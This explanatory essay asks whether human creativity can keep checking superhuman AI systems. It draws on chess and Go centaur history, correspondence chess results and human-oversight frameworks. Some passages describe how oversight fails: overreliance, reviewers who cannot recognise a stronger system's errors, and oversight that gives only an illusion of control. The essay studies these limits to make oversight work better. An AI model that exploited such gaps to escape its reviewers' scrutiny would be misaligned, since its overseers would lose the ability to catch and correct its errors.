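# Does human creativity remain a reliable check on superhuman AI systems?

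## What it means for human creativity to check an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means monitoring what it does and stepping in when something goes wrong. Many plans for overseeing systems that outperform their overseers rely on human creativity. They assume that people frame problems differently from machines and so will keep noticing things that a stronger machine misses. Much of the evidence on this assumption comes from chess and Go players, who have dealt with stronger machines for longer than almost anyone else.

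In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the Korean professional who tops the world rankings in Go, won a three-game match 2–1 against KataGo, a superhuman *engine* (a program that plays chess or Go). Shin had two stones on the board before KataGo made its first move. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, says those stones were worth a lead of 18.5 points and that the match was not on equal terms. The result is easy to misread from the headline of Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), a report in a Korean daily, which translates roughly as a "human victory" over the "AI god of Go" and doesn't mention the handicap.

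Even beating an engine on equal terms would not show that a player can check it. Checking requires correctly identifying a particular move as bad, whereas winning requires good moves over a whole game. In a conversation with the game designer Frank Lantz in *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse recalled that Shin, when commenting on his own championship games, sometimes rejects KataGo's recommended move as an error and names another as correct. This is much closer to what an overseer of AI has to do, but it raises the question of how anyone can know he is right.

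### Detecting, recognising and correcting an error

A *check* is a step at which a person can detect a machine's error, recognise it as one and get it corrected. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, gives almost the same conditions: error detection works to the extent that the errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them and the available interventions take effect.

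One of their examples is a tool that analyses CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability. Suppose the tool gives a low score to a scan that shows a small bleed. The radiologist detects the problem only if something about the scan catches her attention, and she may never look again at a scan with a low score. To recognise the error, she must then conclude that the tool is wrong. That is a separate judgement, because low scores are usually correct and odd patches are often harmless. To correct it, she has to change the report before other doctors act on it, which depends on her time, her authority and the hospital's procedures.

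Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, focus on the overseer rather than the error. As *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarises their position, an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power (she can change what happens), epistemic access (she understands the situation well enough), self-control and fitting intentions. Detecting and recognising both fall under epistemic access, the condition that a superhuman machine makes hardest to meet. A hospital can rewrite its procedures to let a radiologist overrule a tool, but it cannot give her the ability to see what the tool missed.

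Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act draws on similar ideas in requiring human oversight of high-risk systems. In the draft wording that Sterz and colleagues quote, overseers should be able to detect anomalies, interpret the system's output correctly and disregard, override or reverse it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. One common way a check fails unnoticed is *overreliance*, in which a person accepts the machine's answer when her own judgement or evidence would have shown it to be wrong.

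### Creativity, framing, skill and authority

Psychologists usually call an idea creative when it is both new and useful for the task. *Human creativity* is people's ability to produce such ideas. A random move in Go is probably new but almost certainly useless, and a textbook opening is useful but not new, so neither is creative. Many successful checks involve no creativity, such as noticing that the name on a scan belongs to a different patient. People hope that creativity will help them catch errors that no checklist anticipates.

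*Problem framing* is deciding what the question is, what counts as success and which possibilities to consider. The CT tool determines only whether a scan shows a bleed. A doctor who asks whether the patient's symptoms come from something a CT scan cannot show has reframed the problem. Such reframing can be creative, though for an experienced doctor it may be routine. It matters for oversight because a machine can give a perfectly correct answer to the wrong question.

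A radiologist who spots fainter bleeds than the tool does is more skilled at the tool's own task. People lose this advantage when a machine becomes superhuman, but they can still be useful checks. A less accurate reader can catch some of a better reader's mistakes if the two make *independent errors*, meaning that their mistakes do not tend to fall on the same cases.

People also have authority over what they want. A patient can refuse surgery without knowing any medicine, and her refusal counts because it is her body. Gaube and colleagues include judgements about justice and fairness in the work of oversight, and these rest partly on the same kind of authority. People keep this authority however skilled machines become. But a patient who misunderstands what the surgeon proposes has lost most of her ability to catch a mistake, even though she still has every right to refuse. Showing that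 people must stay in charge therefore does not show that they will notice errors.

### Superhuman at a task

A system is *superhuman* when it is better than the best people at a stated task, though not necessarily at every part of it. In the interview with Lantz, Morse says he thinks Shin read out sequences of moves more accurately than KataGo in all three games, while KataGo was far better at judging which side a position favoured. A superhuman system can also have a *blind spot*, a kind of case on which it fails systematically. If such cases rarely come up, its average results will hardly show them.

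The usual yardstick for strength in games is the Elo scale, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, then A's expected score per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

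If a person plays an engine rated 400 points higher, the exponent is 400/400 = 1, so the person's expected score is 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09. Over 100 games, that is about nine points, which could mean nine wins, or eighteen draws and no wins. At a gap of 800 points, the expected score falls to about 0.01.

Ratings compare players only within the pool whose games produced them, so a rating from a list of engines and one from a list of people are not on the same scale. A rating also summarizes the results of whole games, so it doesn't show where the weaker player lost points or whether that player saw more than the stronger one in some positions. Someone with an expected score of 0.01 might still be able to identify a bad move by the engine, and the rating gap does not indicate how often this happens, if ever.

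### Two baselines for a team

A direct way to look for a human contribution is to have a person and a machine work together and measure the result. In chess, such a partnership is usually called a *centaur team*. The person and one or more engines choose moves together, and the person makes the final decision. Whether a team counts as a success depends on the comparison. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, distinguishes *augmentation*, where the team does better than the person alone, from *synergy*, where it does better than both the person alone and the machine alone.

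An experiment they discuss shows how much the standards can differ. The researchers used the same interface and participant pool for different tasks. In both of the tasks below, the AI was right 73% of the time.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The hotel reviews show augmentation without synergy, because the AI helped the people a great deal but they made its results worse. The birds show synergy, so the people and the AI must have had some *complementarity*, meaning that they were strong on different cases, and the team found a way to use this. The hotel figures do not rule out complementarity, since the people may have caught some of the AI's errors but lost more by overruling it where it was right.

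Synergy is a more informative standard than augmentation for a check on a superhuman system, because we would expect augmentation from anyone who copies some of a better machine's answers. Researchers also test for synergy less often. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the review, pools 1,955 comparisons of people with AI against people alone. Only 171 of its comparisons also measure the AI working by itself, so in most of this literature we cannot tell whether the person added anything to the machine.

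Synergy differs from safety because experiments usually measure average accuracy, whereas Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A radiologist who slightly lowers a tool's average accuracy might be well worth employing if she catches the errors that would kill patients.

### Why the question is pressing in December 2026

AI systems now carry out software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, often with many agents working at once, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The people responsible for these systems increasingly review work that they could not have produced themselves, or could not redo in the time they have. Gaube and colleagues identify systems that act on their own across many steps as a new difficulty for oversight. Laws and company procedures still rely on a person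 to check the work at the end. If human creativity remains a reliable check, that person is a real safeguard, and institutions should design the work around what people notice. Otherwise, the review provides little more than reassurance, and those who depend on it may find this out late, because an error that nobody recognises leaves no record of a failed check.

### The argument in four premises

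*Scalable oversight*, which Google DeepMind calls amplified oversight, refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge unaided. A *judge*, which may be a person, an AI or a combination of the two, rates whether an AI's output is correct and acceptable under a *specification*, a statement of what the AI is supposed to do. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that because people and AIs have complementary strengths and weaknesses, combining them should in principle give better oversight than either alone.

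To get from there to the conclusion that human creativity will remain a reliable check on superhuman systems, one needs four premises:

1. People see things that the machine misses.
2. They go on seeing such things as the machine improves.
3. They can tell when they are right and the machine is wrong.
4. The things they see are the ones that matter for safety.

The first premise requires only that people and AI complement each other in some way. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest one reason to expect this. Making a good picture takes an idea of what it should look like and then a lot of routine work to fill it in, and they suppose that people are better at the first and AI is at least as good as people at the second. However, their experiments predate mid-2023, and current systems also supply ideas.

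The premise about improvement needs separate support because a person may catch a machine in a real mistake, and the developers may then train the machine on similar cases until it stops making that mistake. Morse describes KataGo's community doing this with positions that the engine misjudges. After the training, the person's insight is still correct but no longer exposes a mistake. For the check to last, people must keep finding new insights fast enough to keep up with the training.

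As the machine gets better, it becomes harder for a person to know when she is right to overrule it. Suppose the CT tool errs on 10 scans in 1,000 and the radiologist corrects five of those errors. If she also overrules the tool on 1% of the 990 scans it got right, she adds about ten errors. The patients would have done better without her, even though she was right about the five. Bridgers and colleagues list identifying whose judgement is more reliable among the hard questions for their own programme. A reader who replied to their post doubted that human answers can serve as the standard at all on hard problems, because people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection.

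The premise about safety receives less attention than the others, perhaps because it does not arise in games. In Go every mistake loses points, and all points are worth the same. In a hospital or a software company a few errors can cause nearly all of the harm, and human originality will not necessarily be at its best on those few. An engineer might regularly find more elegant designs than an AI system proposes and still overlook the one line of code that switches off an alarm.

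## 1997 to 2008: human and computer teams beat computers at chess

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer. He had narrowly beaten it the year before, and IBM had since doubled its processing power. Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that Deep Blue won by evaluating 200 million possible moves per second, with nothing resembling human intuition. For about ten years after the match, though, teams of people and chess engines kept winning tournaments that engines also entered alone.

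### Advanced Chess

Kasparov had proposed such teams before he lost to Deep Blue. ChessBase's *The Sunday treat* (2010) describes a game he played against Viswanathan Anand in December 1996. On move 20 he considered an aggressive pawn push, decided that it didn't work and moved a bishop instead. The game was drawn after six hours. Meanwhile, people in the press room had analysed the pawn push with the engine Fritz and found that it won because of a bishop move nine moves later. Kasparov told *Der Spiegel* the next day that with a computer he would have had the whole line within five minutes, because "I know where to go".

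He called the idea Advanced Chess. The person would choose which moves to consider, and the engine would calculate whether they were sound. The engine would therefore check the person's ideas, which is the reverse of human oversight of AI.

Kasparov tried playing with a computer's help in June 1998, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. *The Week in Chess 188* (Crowther, 1998) reports that the players had identical PCs with Fritz 5 and opening and endgame databases, and that each had one hour for all his moves. Kasparov expected human creativity to matter even more than usual. He thought the engine would prevent tactical blunders, leaving the players free to plan, and that since both had the same database, the advantage would still come down to "creating a new idea at some point".

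Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month before the León match. The León match ended 3–3, and Kasparov won the blitz play-off. He concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. He also managed his time poorly. Crowther thought that Kasparov consulted the program too much in game one and probably missed a draw in game five for the same reason. On another occasion Kasparov waited several minutes for the program to analyse a line, realised that it would never evaluate the position properly, and chose his move by intuition.

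Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in the following year's match. Speelman (1999) remarked in the newspaper column *Chess* that he had never seen anyone operate the database software as fast as Anand, while Karpov reportedly preferred to study games from printouts. Speelman also considered Anand the stronger player by then, so we can't tell from the score how much Anand's computer skills helped. Both León matches were between centaur teams, so neither tested whether a team was better than its own engine.

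### The 2005 freestyle tournament

In 2005 the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* sponsored the PAL/CSS Freestyle, an online tournament in which entrants could use any help, including engines, books and grandmasters. A qualifier drew 48 participants from twenty countries. The best of them joined titled players and leading computer teams in a main tournament of 43 entrants over eight rounds. Eight advanced to knock-out matches of four games each, with 60 minutes per player plus 15 seconds per move. First prize was $10,000 (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005).

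The favourites were two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer that the PAL Group was itself developing. One had 16 processors and played without human involvement, scoring 3½ out of 8 and finishing 24th. The other had 32 processors and a human helper, but its team had installed this version two days before the event and had not fully tested it. It scored 4 and finished 16th. An entrant called ZackS won the qualifier with 6 out of 7 and the main tournament with 6½ out of 8, finishing a point ahead of the field both times.

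ZackS then won the final 2½–1½ against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with computers and a colleague rated over 2600. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the winners as two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with US ratings of 1685 and just under 1400. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1685 could expect to score about half a point in 100 games against someone rated 2600. Some spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping the amateurs. He denied it and added that the rules would have allowed it.

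The winners described their methods in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary PCs, one borrowed from Cramton's father, and relied mainly on two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move they chose a few candidates, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from moves the engines agreed on. The two players analysed different lines, and when either found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations. Stephen had also played over 10,000 engine games on the tournament's server.

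Stephen's team won the third game of the final, the only one with a winner. Dobrov had neutralised their main opening in game one, so they switched to a backup that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. On move 16 they played a pawn advance that Stephen had found in a recent correspondence game, in a position that opening books rated as fine for Black. By then they had gained two minutes on the clock from the 15-second increments, while Dobrov had used several minutes. On move 23 they rejected the move that almost every engine ranked first and chose a queen move that forced Black to put his queen on a bad square. A few moves later Fritz still rated Black's position as slightly better. By move 34, they wrote, almost any engine would show White winning by force.

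Kasparov concluded from the tournament that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He found it more remarkable that this combination was also superior to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

### What the people did

"Process" covers several different jobs, and only some of them are creative.

Choosing openings left the most room for creativity, because a player could develop an idea at home and use it against an opponent who had an hour to respond. The Danish mathematician who won the fifth freestyle event in 2007 had prepared a move that was both new and useful, giving up a rook for a bishop. Engines of the time didn't suggest it, and his opponents wondered whether his mouse had slipped. Deeper analysis kept reducing White's apparent advantage to nothing, and he won eleven moves later. The ZackS pair's switch of openings was closer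 to problem framing, since they took the key pawn advance from someone else's game and their own contribution was to decide what sort of problem Dobrov would face.

When Shredder and Fritz recommended different moves, Cramton and Stephen chose between them based on what they knew about how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position. Supervising a tool in this way takes long experience with the engines but not much originality, and a person can do it well while playing far worse than either engine.

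Deciding where to search deeper was framing in a narrow sense, because it determined which possibilities the engine examined but did not change the goal. Engines of the time could look only a limited number of moves ahead, so they missed anything important just beyond that limit, a weakness known as the horizon effect. A person could get around this by playing out a promising line on the board and starting a new search from the later position. The ZackS pair listed getting past the horizon effect among their main strengths.

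Spotting positions that the engine misjudged comes closest to a check. In a qualifying game in 2007, the same Danish player reached a position that looked like a certain draw. He had two pawns against one on one side of the board, and he knew that most engines evaluated endings with only kings and pawns badly well before they arose. He looked for a hidden win and found one, starting with a rook check whose strength no engine he tried could detect in reasonable time and leading to a clearly won pawn ending. His opponent chose the wrong way to force the draw and lost. Noticing the warning sign was skilled supervision, because the engines' weakness was already known, but finding the win took more imagination. He could be sure he was right because he could follow the line to a position simple enough to judge.

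Human players also supervised their engines by managing the clock. Engines can budget their own time, but someone has to decide when another five minutes of analysis is worthwhile. Kasparov misjudged this at León, but the ZackS pair managed it well in the decisive game, using time they had saved in the opening to test which plans worked.

### Regan's measurements

Tournament results mix all of these jobs with luck and hardware. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan measured the quality of the moves directly. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, compared 129 games from the finals of the fifth, sixth and eighth PAL/CSS events with 84 games from the same period between seven of the strongest engines playing alone. They had a later engine, Rybka 3, evaluate all the reasonable moves in each position. If $v_i$ is the value of the best move in position $i$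 and $v'_i$ the value of the move actually played, then the average error over $N$ positions is

$$\text{AD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(v_i - v'_i)$$

A statistical model related the players' choices and errors to a rating on the Elo scale. It can also estimate how often a player of a fixed strength, such as 2500, would pick the engine's top move in a given set of positions. A high figure means that the positions are *forcing*, with one move much better than the alternatives.

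| | Engines alone | Freestyle finals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating, all moves (2σ range) | 2985 (2954–3016) | 3106 (3078–3133) |
| Rating, up to move 60 (2σ range) | 3056 (3023–3088) | 3112 (3084–3141) |
| Top-move rate for a 2500 player, all moves | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Top-move rate for a 2500 player, up to move 60 | 51.7% | 54.9% |

Over all moves, the freestyle players rated 121 points higher than the engines, which would give them an expected score of about 0.67 per game. But the engines' games ran much longer, and the moves after move 60 lowered their measured rating. When Regan and colleagues cut all the games off at move 60, the gap fell to 56 points, or an expected score of about 0.58. They report that this gap is under three standard errors. I think this is decent but not overwhelming evidence of synergy, and by 2013 the best engines had caught up.

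The bottom two rows show that the teams' games were also more forcing, and the cutoff doesn't remove this difference. Regan and colleagues conclude that human oversight brought the games to a crisis earlier than engines playing alone would have. The people therefore changed the character of the games as well as correcting individual moves. It is less clear that this helped. Players without computers show the same preference for forcing positions, and Regan and colleagues suggest that keeping more options open may often be better. But a team with an hour on the clock can check a forcing line more thoroughly than a position with ten plausible moves, so the preference may have suited how these teams worked.

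Many freestyle teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, which could have biased any analysis made with Rybka 3. Regan's online study *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* therefore used a different engine, Stockfish 4, and included all eight PAL/CSS events. It compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines from the same years. Freestyle performances took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's first choice, but just under half when ranked by average error.

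The discrepancy matters because forcing positions make it easier to match an engine's first choice, so some of the teams' dominance on that measure may come from the positions they chose rather than from better moves. Average error is a closer test of quality, and the teams did no better than the engines on it. But the engines with the lowest average error had more time per game than the freestyle players, so the near-tie may understate the teams' strength.

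### How much the tournaments prove

Kasparov's formula fits the 2005 result, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of process. Cramton and Stephen were weak at unaided chess but very experienced with engines, which may have been the more important skill. The result also doesn't look like pure luck, given their scores in the earlier stages and ChessBase's later report that Cramton had qualified for the final of the eighth event.

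Other winners fit the formula less well. Vasik Rajlich, an International Master who wrote Rybka, won the third and sixth events, and ChessBase noted that a grandmaster had joined his team for the third. His wins combined a strong human, a strong machine and, presumably, a good process.

Engines playing alone also did better than the 2005 story suggests. Nickel reported in *Freestyle tournament* that a copy of Rybka, running on a single Pentium without human intervention, was the clear winner of the second event's main tournament. At the sixth event, which had 112 participants, a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first in the qualifying stage (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007) and sixth in the final (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). Most teams could not outperform a good unattended engine over a whole tournament,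 so the case for a human contribution depends on a small number of very good teams.

The comparison between those teams and computers playing alone is also hard to interpret. An unattended engine has nobody to change its openings when an opponent has prepared for them, or to restart it when it fails. ChessBase's *Who will be the next Freestyle Champion* reports that engines crashed often enough at the third event that people had to enter the stand-alone Rybkas' moves by hand in the tie-breaks. Hardware further complicates the comparison, because Regan's baseline engines each ran on one processor core, while freestyle entrants could use as many machines as they could get.

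Some of the apparent human insight in the freestyle results may have been work that a better program could have done. A fair test of human judgement would have included a simple program that had the same computers, engines and opening preparation as the human teams, and that compared the engines' recommendations and chose between them. The freestyle events had no such entrant. If the human teams had beaten one, we could credit the people with seeing something about the positions that the engines missed.

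## 2008 to 2026: what the human still adds in chess

Engines have since taken over most of the jobs people did in the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, though people still decide which openings to study.

### How engines took over the work

In 2004 a player could gain a lot just by letting an engine run longer. Vladimir Kramnik entered game eight of that year's world championship match with a line that his engine had rated as winning. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) reports that his opponent, Peter Leko, gave an engine more time on the same line and saw that his own attack would succeed first. Today's engines solve the position easily. Better hardware and search methods let them search deeper than before without human guidance on where to look.

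People kept their advantage over machines longer in judging quiet positions than in tactics. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) cites tests from the early 1980s in which machines excelled at tactics while people did better at positional problems, especially those involving pawn structure. Conventional engines scored positions with rules their programmers had written, and an experienced player could learn where those rules went wrong.

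AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to score positions by playing against itself, starting from only the rules of chess. In its first match against Stockfish, then the strongest engine, it won 28 games and drew 72. Wilkenfeld's 2019 essay *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?* reports that it won 155 games and lost 6 in a rematch of 1,000. The method soon spread to ordinary users. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, note that Leela Chess Zero, a similar open-source engine, appeared within months and won the engine championship in 2019. Stockfish, also free, then added a neural network and regained the title in 2020.

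Endgame tables list the exact result, with perfect play, of every position with up to a certain number of pieces, so those positions no longer require judgement. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players claim a result from the tables without playing on. One ICCF veterans' final that began in 2019 accepted claims from six-piece tables, and another ICCF event accepts seven-piece ones. In 2007, one freestyle player profited from knowing that engines handled pawn endings badly. That knowledge no longer helps in the endings the tables cover, because an engine that consults them cannot misjudge those endings.

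Opening preparation has changed less, since a person still chooses what to look at. Elite players run engines around the clock and compare the engines' evaluations, but the engine usually settles whether an idea is sound. It served as a check on the creativity of Judit Polgár, who once ranked eighth in the world. She told Wilkenfeld that she was a very creative player and that the computer often showed that her creative ideas were not necessarily good.

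### When did centaurs lose their advantage?

No single result shows when people stopped improving on their engines' play. Regan found that the best engines of 2013 had caught up with the freestyle teams, but this compares newer engines with older teams. A team using a 2013 engine might still have played better than the engine alone.

In August 2014 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played four games against Stockfish. He had help from Rybka, an older engine, in two of them, and Stockfish started a pawn down in the other two. He lost two games and drew two. The match is weak evidence about human-engine teams, because Rybka helped in only two games and was much weaker than Stockfish. A better test would have paired him with Stockfish against another copy of Stockfish.

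Freestyle events continued after the PAL/CSS series ended in 2008. Krakowski and colleagues collected every official centaur and engine tournament held up to 2017, along with the same players' ordinary games. Draws made up 39% of the ordinary games, 54% of the centaur games and 77% of the engine games. Centaur players made far fewer serious mistakes than they did without engines. Since the three groups of games come from different kinds of tournament, we can't infer from these figures whether a centaur would have beaten an engine.

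Popular accounts nevertheless give dates for the end of the centaur era. You On AI's *The Chess Complementarity Shift* dates centaur dominance to about 2000 to 2015, and puts the turning point at engines about 400 Elo points stronger than the best human. The timeline in *AI in Chess* (2026) ends the era around 2014. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February 2026 that it had lasted 15 or 20 years after Deep Blue's victory, which would put its end between 2012 and 2017. None of these accounts cites a match or tournament in which centaurs stopped winning, and a 400-point rating gap would not prove that they had.

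The opposite claim, that teams of humans and computers are still better than any computer alone, is no better supported. Wilkenfeld made it in 2019 without citing a result. The evidence supports only a rough conclusion that the best teams had a modest advantage in 2008, which shrank over the following decade until it was hardly detectable in results.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess is the longest-running test of people working with engines. The ICCF allows players to use engines even in its world championship. Players typically have 50 days for every ten moves, which gives them plenty of time to look for any ideas that engines miss.

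The final tables for ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final* show that the winner's margin shrank between the two events. Each had 17 players and 136 games. For later finals, the list of champions in *World Correspondence Chess Championship* shows how often players shared the title.

| Final | Years | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24th | 2009–2011 | One champion, with 6 wins and 10 draws |
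| 29th | 2015–2018 | One champion, with 3 wins and 13 draws |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | Three joint champions |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | One champion |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | Ten joint champions |

Even the few decisive games in recent finals often had little to do with the quality of play. In the 32nd final, nobody except the last-placed player won or lost more than two games. A contributor to the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio* ran a couple of that player's losses through Stockfish and found the final positions even, so he had probably lost for some reason other than bad moves.

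The 33rd final ended in a ten-way tie for the title. Uski (2023), in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, counted 55 finished games in November 2023, all draws, and joked that 17 versions of Stockfish were playing. Aleksandr Dronov, a finalist and three-time champion, died on 7 December, and by the end of the month the table showed nine wins. If the remaining games were draws, the players awarded those wins would have tied for first. This probably explains most of the tie, although there were nine wins and ten champions.

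Draws are also the normal result below world championship level. In ICCF's *WS/MN/B/34*, a 13-player event that began in 2021, seven players drew all twelve of their games, and the last-place player had three of the event's losses.

These results limit how much people can be adding. If each game in the 33rd final had a 5% chance of producing a winner, the probability of 55 draws in a row would be $0.95^{55}$, or about 6%. The true rate was therefore probably below 5%, though the games that finished first may have been more likely than the rest to be drawn. A person who could regularly find winning ideas that the opponent's engine overlooked would have won more games than this.

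The draws can also hide a real contribution. Chess has a wide drawing margin, so a player can make several small errors and still not lose. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the total errors of players A and B, measured in pawns, and suppose that A wins only if

$$e_B - e_A > m$$

where $m$ is the margin. If $m$ is 1 and B's errors come to 0.5, then a person who reduces A's errors from 0.4 to 0.1 has made A's play much more accurate, but the game is a draw either way. When every game ends in a draw, each player scores ½ per game, and the Elo formula gives a rating difference of zero however much their accuracy differs.

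The human contribution to correspondence chess is hard to measure for two other reasons. Both players use engines and add their own judgement, so equal contributions would cancel out. There is also no entrant that always plays Stockfish's first choice after a fixed number of hours. If such an entrant also drew all its games, we would know that the people were adding nothing to the results, though they might still be adding something to the moves.

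Uri Blass, replying to Uski, expected that if there was a single win, it would come from someone miscopying the engine's move. Blass believed that all the players checked their intended moves with Stockfish, but supposed that they sometimes chose moves it had not suggested. On this account, people can still choose their own moves, as long as the engine does not evaluate them as mistakes.

### Does chess skill help a centaur?

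The 2005 victory of two amateurs suggested that the human in a centaur team does not need to be a strong chess player. Krakowski and colleagues tested this by following 112 players who had entered centaur or engine tournaments. Using results from 3,281 tournaments between 2000 and 2017, they estimated how a player's ordinary Elo rating affected the chance of a win, draw or loss.

In ordinary games, a rating one standard deviation higher (183 points) raised the chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing by about 16. In 905 centaur games, the same difference had no detectable effect on winning and only a very small effect on losing. A Bayesian analysis, which can also support the absence of an effect, gave strong evidence that chess skill made no material difference in centaur games.

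Some people were still better centaurs than others. The researchers gave each player a second score based on earlier centaur results. Players who scored one standard deviation higher were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. This score was not clearly related to ordinary chess strength. The researchers found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners, and ten of these had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average was 1,994, below the US federation's expert level.

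Strong players drifted away from centaur chess over the years, but this doesn't seem to explain the findings. In 2005 the average rating was 2,462 in centaur events and 2,487 in ordinary ones, and the findings held when the researchers looked only at 2005 to 2008, before most of the strong players had left.

The second score is harder to interpret. Krakowski and colleagues attribute it to skill in selecting engines, adjusting their settings and building opening databases. They controlled for the engine's rating but not for the computer's speed. A player who always used a faster machine would also get consistently good results. Uski thought that one finalist in the 33rd correspondence championship was using server processors with 256 threads, so hardware differences may be large.

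The study compares centaurs with other centaurs, so it cannot show that any of them improved on an unattended engine. It does suggest that the better centaurs did not stand out for their ability to find good chess moves, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to check an engine's moves by understanding chess. The remaining human advantage seems to come from knowing how to set up and run the machine.

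### Choosing between a weaker and a stronger player

A weaker player can improve a stronger one's results only if someone knows when to follow the weaker player. Shoresh and Loewenstein isolated this problem by replacing the human player with a version of Maia, a program trained to imitate humans, rated 1900, a strong amateur level. They paired it with Leela, which had learned entirely from self-play. Both programs chose moves without searching ahead. If they chose the same move, the team played it. Otherwise, a "manager" picked one of the two.

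The team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one as White and one as Black from each of 500 opening positions. In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. The table gives the average score per game.

| Who chose the move | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Expert manager, shallow search | 0.48 |
| Expert manager, best result at any depth | 0.50 |
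| Trained manager | 0.54 |
| Oracle | 0.80 |

The expert manager was another Stockfish engine, which evaluated both suggestions. At its greatest search depth, it would have scored 0.94 playing its own moves, but choosing between Maia's and Leela's moves raised the team's score to only about 0.50. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it evaluated each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game. A sharp sacrifice, for example, may be a mistake for Maia even if it is the best move for a player who can follow it up.

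The trained manager did better with much less chess knowledge. It received the position but not the two suggested moves, and learned from the results of earlier games which partner to rely on in each kind of position. It also learned some chess, such as paying more attention to pieces under attack. But it was trained with these two partners against this opponent, and would need retraining for another team.

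The researchers then kept Maia fixed and paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela, strengthening the opponent as well so that Leela alone always scored about half the points. Both the expert and the trained manager still achieved synergy with the weakest of the three, but neither did with the other two. The oracle still made large gains even in the most unequal team, though it rarely chose Maia's move. Maia's useful contributions were now a few important moves among many bad ones, and neither the expert nor the trained manager could pick them out.

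The oracle's score is less encouraging than it looks. The oracle chose each move by simulating the rest of the game with the opponent's actual program, so it had Stockfish's replies in advance. Some of its gains may have come from steering this particular opponent into mistakes, rather than from any chess insight that Maia added to Leela's. The experiment also involved no people, and Maia could only suggest a move, whereas a person can explain an idea or ask the engine to examine it further.

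A human manager would also need to recognise when to prefer each player. Shoresh and Loewenstein compared the positions where the trained manager preferred Maia with those where it preferred Leela, on familiar features such as material, pawn structure and the freedom of the king. No single feature separated the two groups well. The best scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 means no difference and 1 is the highest. A neural network that combined the features could still produce synergy in the equal team, but a simple weighted sum of them could not. The old rule of thumb that people should trust themselves on pawn structure no longer identifies where the human-like player is better.

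### Fortresses and composed puzzles

A person can still know that an engine is wrong in some positions, such as a *fortress*, a defensive arrangement that the other side cannot break however much extra material it has. An engine counts the material and searches many lines without changing its evaluation. A person may instead ask whether the attacker can ever make progress, and see that every route is closed. This is problem framing, and it also lets the person confirm the answer, because one argument covers all the lines.

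Players have also beaten engines in closed positions. In 2008 Nakamura defeated Rybka, then the top engine, by blocking the position and offering material until the engine pushed too hard for a win. Zahavy and colleagues call this a notable exception, since successful examples of such tactics became rarer as engines improved.

They also tested AlphaZero on positions that people had collected or composed to trick computers. One set contained fortresses and positions like a well-known puzzle by the physicist Roger Penrose, in which White looks lost but can draw by moving the king between safe squares. A version of AlphaZero with a smaller training budget solved about 4% of this set, even with a million simulations per position, and about 12% of another set of difficult puzzles.

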